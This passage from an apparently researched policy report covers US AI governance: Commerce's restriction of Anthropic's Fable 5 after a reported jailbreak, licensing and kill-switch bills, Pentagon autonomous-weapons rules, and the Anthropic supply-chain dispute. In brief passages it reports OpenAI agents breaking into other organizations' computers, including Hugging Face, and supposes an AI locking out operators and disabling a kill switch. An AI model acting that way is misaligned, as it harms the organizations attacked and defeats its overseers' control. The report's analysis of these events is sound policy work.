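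Commerce has two plausible answers. The first is that access may give away part of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a transfer of technology. The second answer, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some replies are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not single out any replies.

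The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order bans access by every foreign person, including civilians in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending that concern to every foreign person.

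The order also covered too little for its apparent purpose. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, and the foreign engineers who might have helped fix it would still have been locked out.

Just Security argues that the rules fit models poorly because they were designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model produces new information on demand, sometimes for anonymous users. If a court ruled on a similar order, the government would have a respectable argument for restricting the model's weights but a weak one for restricting ordinary customers' use.

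### Whether this is licensing in practice

Two research groups with very different politics, the Center for American Progress on the left and the Foundation for American Innovation on the right, have published the same charge: the administration has created a licensing system without a law. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it de facto and involuntary. The argument has four premises:

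1. Licensing exists in practice when a developer needs official consent to release a model and expects to suffer for going ahead without it.
2. Anthropic refused an official request to withdraw its models, and the government then forced them off the market.
3. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request and waited for clearance.
4. Other developers will expect the same treatment and will seek consent before they release a model.

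The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." But this disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes. It does not mention export law, which Lutnick relied on, so officials could follow the order's wording and still make release depend on their consent.

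A better defense would start from the Anthropic case, which looks more like a product recall than a refused license. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and nobody stopped the release on June 9. The order came three days later, after a specific report of a flaw. If the government's consent was already required, Anthropic either had it or launched without it and faced no consequences until the Amazon report.

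The release of GPT-5.6 is much better evidence for the critics, because the government intervened before the public launch and decided which customers could have the product. OpenAI's motives are less certain. The Center for American Progress is sure that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI may also have wanted a good relationship with the officials writing the testing framework.

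Kessler came close to conceding the argument's last premise. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau can restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the process set out in the order. He was describing a voluntary process backed by a penalty, which is very close to a license.

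The label therefore fits the events of June and July 2026. Without the text of the August framework, it is harder to judge whether the label fits the system that followed.

Companies would be better off under a formal license in one respect, since a statute would normally specify what an applicant must prove and how to appeal. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said that the approval requirements "change constantly" and are secret even from the administration. Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a President who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

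### Proposals for a public process

The Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, proposes three reforms. First, Commerce would publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal, and Congress would then put them into law. Second, Congress would assign each agency a role by statute. CAISI would evaluate models, CISA would supply information about threats, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could enforce a restriction only after a written finding from CAISI. Third, the executive branch would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model. Four congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal.

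This plan would give CAISI the decisive role, but the Council admits that the center lacks money and a confirmed director. Companies might also share less with CAISI if their own disclosures could lead to a ban. A more basic problem is that the harm test would make officials wait until harm had begun, even if they already knew that a model could help criminals shut down hospitals. A standard that also covered imminent harm would avoid this, but it would also give officials more room to speculate.

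Under a licensing law, the decision would come before the release. Days before the June order, Amodei called for something similar, a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favoritism. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and possibly license advanced models. To be fair to applicants, the law would need published standards, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal to a court.

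The main drawback is delay, including for the security teams that OpenAI worried about. Congress would also have to decide whether a model is approved or refused if the agency misses its deadline. If models were approved by default, as they are under the American AI Security Act, an understaffed agency would let dangerous ones through. Refusal by default would allow the agency to block a product without explaining why.

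The case for a license is stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are public. A shutdown order can stop the developer's own service, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. An American license also would not stop foreign developers from publishing their own models' weights.

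The Center for American Progress would accept a power to restrict models temporarily if the President disclosed each use and courts could review it. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Congress would generally have to pass a new law to do that, and the President who imposed the restriction could veto it, so court review would probably protect a company better.

Some remedies would not need a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security publish a temporary entry on its control list, with technical limits that apply to every developer. This would be fairer than a private letter, but the same bureau would still make the decision, and it would not resolve the dispute over remote access.

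Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no trusted process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The Fable 5 case supports this argument. A better filter eventually fixed the problem, so if the government had had the power to order that fix by a set date, it might have dealt with the risk without an 18-day shutdown.

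### First Amendment limits on a license

A licensing law for models would also have to respect freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop someone from publishing until an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor may delay a film only for a short, fixed time, must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech, and must get a prompt decision from a judge.

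Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, raised this objection in the 1990s, when the government required him to get an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program. He won in a federal trial court and before an appeals panel, which found that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* protections. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling has limited value as a precedent.

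Model weights are less obviously speech than source code, because people cannot read them to learn an idea. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Under the *Freedman* approach, an agency might have 30 days to examine a model and would then have to clear it or ask a judge to block it.

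This would give federal courts the final decision. Judges would have to assess classified evidence about hacking or biology within weeks, and they could not reverse a mistaken decision to allow publication. The Constitution also may not require these protections for a company that keeps its weights private and sells access, since a court could treat this as an ordinary commercial service. A clear deadline and a hearing would still be useful to such a company.

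### Bills for shutdowns and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a technical means of slowing, suspending or stopping them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order its use after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

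The order would require a trigger, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a computing threshold. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

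These triggers would probably not have justified the order against Fable 5, which had caused no known deaths or damage and had not escaped anyone's control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting them. But Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models, and one of those agents ran on an internal prototype.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* claims in its title that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That is too strong, but the switch would be an attractive target for hackers, and an AI system that had locked out its operators might also have disabled the switch. The choice of Homeland Security is a more immediate weakness. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA, the part of the department with the most relevant skills, had lost a third of its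 staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," including one that a company is still developing or uses only internally. Commerce could act before anyone was hurt, but it would have to predict that a risk was imminent. This is a problem because Commerce made a prediction quickly in June without consulting other departments. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, according to Lau and colleagues.

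Other members of Congress want to stop some models from being built. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a narrower bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

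A ban would give the new agency more power over private developers than any federal body has now, and its scope would depend heavily on how the banned systems were defined. AI already speeds up research at the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organizations' computers. If traits like these were enough, the ban would cover systems already in use. Developers could escape a definition that required every listed trait by training a model to lack one of them. A ban would also bind only developers subject to American law. Supporters could answer that such a pause is the only remedy discussed here that does not depend on officials noticing a dangerous model in time.

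## Who sets the rules for AI in weapons and military operations

The Defense Department writes most of the rules for its own AI weapons. The main one is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last updated it in January 2023. Congress has never enacted the directive's standards, so the department can change them without a vote in Congress. In recent defense bills, Congress has mainly asked the department to give notice when it changes these rules or makes exceptions to them.

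### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has already chosen. A missile that homes in on one particular ship is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, because nobody chose those tanks beforehand.

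Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this phrase requires human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Under the directive, a commander could therefore study an area, decide to launch an autonomous weapon there, and let it find and attack targets without anyone approving each shot.

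How much judgment is "appropriate" remains unclear. Two specialists quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) see this as a problem. Lushenko said terms such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation, and Tsotniashvili said ambiguity helps those who deploy the systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means, but prefers updating the existing definitions to starting again. Some flexibility makes sense, since shooting down a missile headed for a ship allows less time for thought than planning a strike on a city. But a standard this loose makes it hard for anyone outside the department to show that a weapon violates it.

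Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development starts. Before it goes into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Officials can stop a bad design at the first review, while it is still cheap to change, and can consider test results at the second.

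Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews for "urgent military need." Everyone who can approve a weapon, request a waiver or grant one works inside the department, so the process can restrain an overeager program office but is a weak check on a secretary who wants a weapon quickly.

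### What Congress has added since fiscal year 2024

Congress has used three annual defense bills in a row to learn more about how the department applies the directive. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, explaining the reasons for the change. The fiscal 2025 act added yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.

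Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting one of these waivers. The notice must name the weapon, explain the decision and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

A committee that reads all of this should know the current rule, the weapons approved under it and the exceptions. But it finds out afterward, and none of the provisions lets it block a weapon or a waiver. Section 1061 also does not require a second notice when the department extends a waiver. If the deputy secretary grants a six-month waiver for a new attack drone on January 10, 2027, the committees must hear about it by February 9, but they need not hear about an extension in July. Basumallik and colleagues suggest an amendment that would require notice of extensions, along with regular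 updates on waivers that have no end date.

The fiscal 2026 act also set work for the department on AI more generally. Three of its provisions matter most here.

| Provision | What the department must produce | Dates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533, model assessment | A standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for buying new ones | Team in place by June 1, 2026; method by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 | "Major" systems exclude those with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research or testing |
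| Section 1535, AI Futures Steering Committee | A policy and forecast for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence | Committee in place by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027; committee ends December 31, 2027 | No staff or budget of its own |
| Section 1513, supplier security | Physical and cybersecurity requirements for contractors that develop, store or host AI | Status update by June 16, 2026 | The department decides how to weigh security against slower development |

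The assessment method under section 1533 will arrive slowly, given that companies release new frontier models many times a year. Congress also set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues worry about the 500-user threshold because a very powerful system might be available to only a few people. A model that helps 40 planners choose targets could matter more than one that helps 40,000 clerks write email, but only the second would clearly need an assessment.

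The steering committee is more senior than the assessment team, since the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. But both are very busy and may delegate the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disagreements. The law requires the committee to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. It then has 11 months left to put the findings into practice and does not have to report again.

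Section 1513 targets threats such as corrupted training data and dishonest insiders. The department must turn its security framework into contract rules, but it must first weigh the benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Its leaders have already shown that they prefer speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January strategy memo that "speed wins."

The public can't easily check whether the department is complying. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the steering committee existed, three months after the deadline to create it. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law did not require it to announce the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The briefings and updates under the other two sections go to congressional committees, which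 do not have to publish them.

### NSPM-11 and the 90-day rewrite

While the department was working through these assignments, Trump gave it a second set with shorter deadlines. NSPM-11, whose subject line is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), organizes its policy under four headings:

- Adoption means getting the most advanced models to military and intelligence staff without delay.
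- Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology where possible and customizing it where necessary.
- Assurance means making sure that systems are reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable them without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability means that commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties.

The memorandum also gave agencies 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to speed up the purchase of advanced models. The second deadline fell on October 3, 2026, about eight months before the standard assessment method under section 1533 is due. The department may therefore be buying models faster before it has decided how to assess them.

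In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the two former officials disagree somewhat about how much changed when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's NSM-25. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a real shift, because Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards agency, while Trump brought it inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because the emphasis on human accountability fits the Biden memorandum and people already expected an update to Directive 3000.09. He mainly doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

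The department's 90-day deadline to update Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3. The memorandum required the update to reflect AI's changing abilities and respect the chain of command, but did not specify how much human judgment a weapon should allow.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the schedule in a June 15 letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into doing so, and that allies might then restrict American bases or flights. Gallego wanted answers by June 26.

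By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive. The department may have finished one and kept it internal. If so, the fiscal 2024 act required it to brief the defense committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not announce it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg News obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

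A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official described current practice and the chapter describes the future. But the notice rules have a gap, because Congress asked for a briefing when the department changes Directive 3000.09, not when it changes targeting doctrine, which is a separate document.

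### The Pentagon's record on its own commitments

The department's record gives some idea of how it treats AI rules that no outside body can enforce. In 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI, and in 2021 it added six "tenets" on topics such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

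The department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks by April 2026. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized jobs, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to hire more people during a reorganization. As part of that reorganization, the division's parent office already reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

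The GAO also surveyed officials in charge of 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 10 projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

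Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that part of the problem is that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. Directive 3000.09 has a higher status and names the officials who must approve a weapon, so the department may follow it more closely. But the directive depends on some of the same expertise in testing and monitoring. The department agreed with the GAO's recommendations to give the council clear duties and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by October 22.

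### The Minab school strike

The rules matter most when something goes wrong. In the gravest known case, an American strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The strike came early in the war that the United States and Israel entered with Iran on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

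AI came into the question because of Maven, a system the department established in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. The current version, which Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war begins.

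The cause of the strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software misidentified the building, passed on old data accurately, or had nothing to do with the choice of target.

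Directive 3000.09 probably had little bearing on the strike. Nothing public suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself. Maven helps people find targets, while the directive's senior reviews concern weapons that can choose their own targets. The waiver notices and annual reports to Congress depend on the same directive, so they probably would not have covered Maven either. The assessments under section 1533 are more likely to cover Maven, since a system used across the armed forces would almost certainly pass the 500-user threshold. But the first of those assessments are not due until nearly two years after the strike.

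A rule that a human must approve every strike might not have helped either. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who took time to think would still have been looking at the wrong information. It would help more to require a fresh check of a building's current use and to show the officer the age of the data behind a recommendation. The software would also have to record what it displayed, so that investigators could distinguish human error from technical error.

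Congress could have helped by setting a deadline for the Pentagon to report on the investigation. The notice requirements for autonomous weapons set no such deadline for strikes that people chose with AI's help, although such strikes are likely to be much more common than strikes by autonomous weapons for now.

### The House and Senate texts for fiscal year 2027

Both chambers' defense bills for fiscal 2027 deal with autonomous weapons, but the Senate Armed Services Committee would leave the department much less discretion.

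| Subject | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The department updates it within a year of enactment | Congress puts standards and the review process into law |
| Human role | Procedures must identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force | People must be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control |
| Records | A department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Records of target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses |
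| Waiver for urgent need | Left to the department | Not directly addressed |

The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that testers can check. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of this language to a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

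The text does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also ban using the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds these protections less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

The record-keeping and incident provisions are most relevant to a case like Minab, because investigators could use them to learn what data lay behind a target and whether similar errors had happened before. Their value would depend on whether the final law covered software that recommends targets as well as the weapons that attack them. Testing is another weak point, because the Senate text relies on the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that systems work in realistic conditions,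 while the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight. The criticism is largely right, although the House provision would let investigators know, after a bad strike, which commander or operator had authorized it and who could have stopped it. In the Minab case, knowing this would not explain what the software showed those people.

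The bill's prospects were uncertain in early December. In November, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected negotiators to finish it along with the defense spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Spending and Iran, which had held the bill up in July, were still the main obstacles, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The AI provisions could therefore fail because of disputes unrelated to AI.

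If the bill fails, its supporters can try again from a stronger position. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in January, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, is in line to lead the House committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth is trying to bring the military's scattered drone work together under a four-star officer. On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) obtained the November 30 schedule and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The organizers planned to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. They added that if no legislation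 came, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

Accounts differ on whether a new combatant command needs a new law. Vincent reports that one must be authorized by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites an existing statute that lets the President create one and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more convincing because it identifies the law and a precedent. Even so, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

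Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would authorize a similar command, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The House bill has no such section. By early December, House Armed Services Committee Chairman Mike Rogers had signaled difficulty, and support looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

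A single command could help with accountability, because Congress could question one officer about drones and robots. But if the command responsible for spreading autonomous weapons also ran the main tests of whether they worked, it would have a conflict of interest. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who does not answer to the command, would then be even more important.

### Writing the directive into law

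The best argument for a statute is the rewrite that Trump ordered in June. A President and a secretary who want fewer limits can change the directive in three months, possibly in private, and the next administration can change it again. If Congress enacted the standard of human judgment and the two reviews, the department could still add rules but could not remove those requirements. Nguyen wants Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law once the department has issued them. This would make the rules more durable, which would be a drawback if the revision turned out to be weak.

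One argument for leaving the rules as policy is that drone warfare changes fast. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on September 28 Hegseth ordered the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Congress could not have acted so quickly. But the same power would let a secretary hurry the review of a weapon meant to kill people.

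Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows what a detailed statute could achieve and how it could go wrong. It would require a new review if a weapon's algorithms or intended targets changed materially, which is important for software that developers update often. It would also remove the exemption for systems that defend bases and ships if those systems operated over densely populated areas.

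Other parts of the bill are harder to defend. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could select only targets that a person had already chosen. This is a sensible precaution against a runaway drone, but enemies jam radio links, and one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons is that they can keep fighting without a link. The bill also gives "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" to the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the system. Read literally, that could be a general far from the battle who never sees the target. The section on reviews has no waiver for urgent need, so a commander might have to wait for two rounds of approval in Washington while troops were under attack.

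Congress could avoid most of these problems by putting less detail into law. The directive's basic standard of human judgment dates from 2012 and has remained in place through large changes in technology. The requirement for senior approval before development and again before use also does not depend on a particular kind of software. Congress could enact both, keep the waiver with its 30-day notice, and leave test methods and technical definitions to the department. Such a law would also be less likely to intrude on the President's command of a particular battle.

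Basumallik and colleagues suggest another safeguard for a more prescriptive law: having it expire after one or two years. Congress would then have to review the rules, and the department could report what had caused trouble in practice. The yearly defense bill would give Congress a regular opportunity to renew them.

A two-year expiry date would work well for technical standards but less well for the basic limits. Developing a weapon often takes longer than two years, so a program could start under one set of rules and reach the battlefield after they had lapsed. A renewal could also fail because of an unrelated dispute, such as the current ones over Iran and the budget, and the limits would then disappear without a vote to remove them. Congress could avoid this by applying the expiry date only to the technical standards.

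Horowitz is concerned that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets, a problem that applies to any statute. A law makes violations clearer, but the committees still have to look for them and be willing to withhold money. The steering committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, four weeks after Democrats take control, which will give the new chairmen an early chance to show how closely they intend to check.

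## Whether an AI supplier may limit military use

The Defense Department gets its most capable AI models from private companies, and a company can try to restrict their use through its contract. Where no statute restricts a use, the contract may be the only limit that the department cannot change by itself. The department accepted two such limits from Anthropic for about two years. It is unsettled what the government may do to a supplier that insists on keeping a limit that officials no longer want.

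### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restrictions did not trouble officials at first. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

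That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI made it so easy to analyze information about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

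Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would formally designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a risk to the military implied that the military could do without Claude.

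Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Talks continued, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close." They never reached a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

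### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The first, Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, came from a defense bill that Congress wrote in 2010, when it was worried about hostile code in imported technology. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

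| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a technology product to disrupt its use |
| Main steps | Consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress | Similar steps, plus notice to the supplier and 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone in an urgent case |
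| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Latest ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue in two places because courts review the two kinds of decision differently (Mayer Brown, 2026). The 2018 act gives a supplier 60 days after notice to go to the appeals court (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

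Neither law supports a boycott as broad as the one Hegseth announced. In the California case, Justice Department lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's account. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the broader boycott, but he never withdrew it.

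### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become hostile in the press. The government usually has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's. Lin held that the government could not claim that freedom here because it had gone far beyond canceling a contract.

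Section 3252 did not fit the case either. In Lin's reading, Congress aimed the law at covert sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The department never explained why milder measures, such as replacing Claude through normal purchasing rules, would not work. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

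Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses said the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government did not contradict them. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could pose the same risk.

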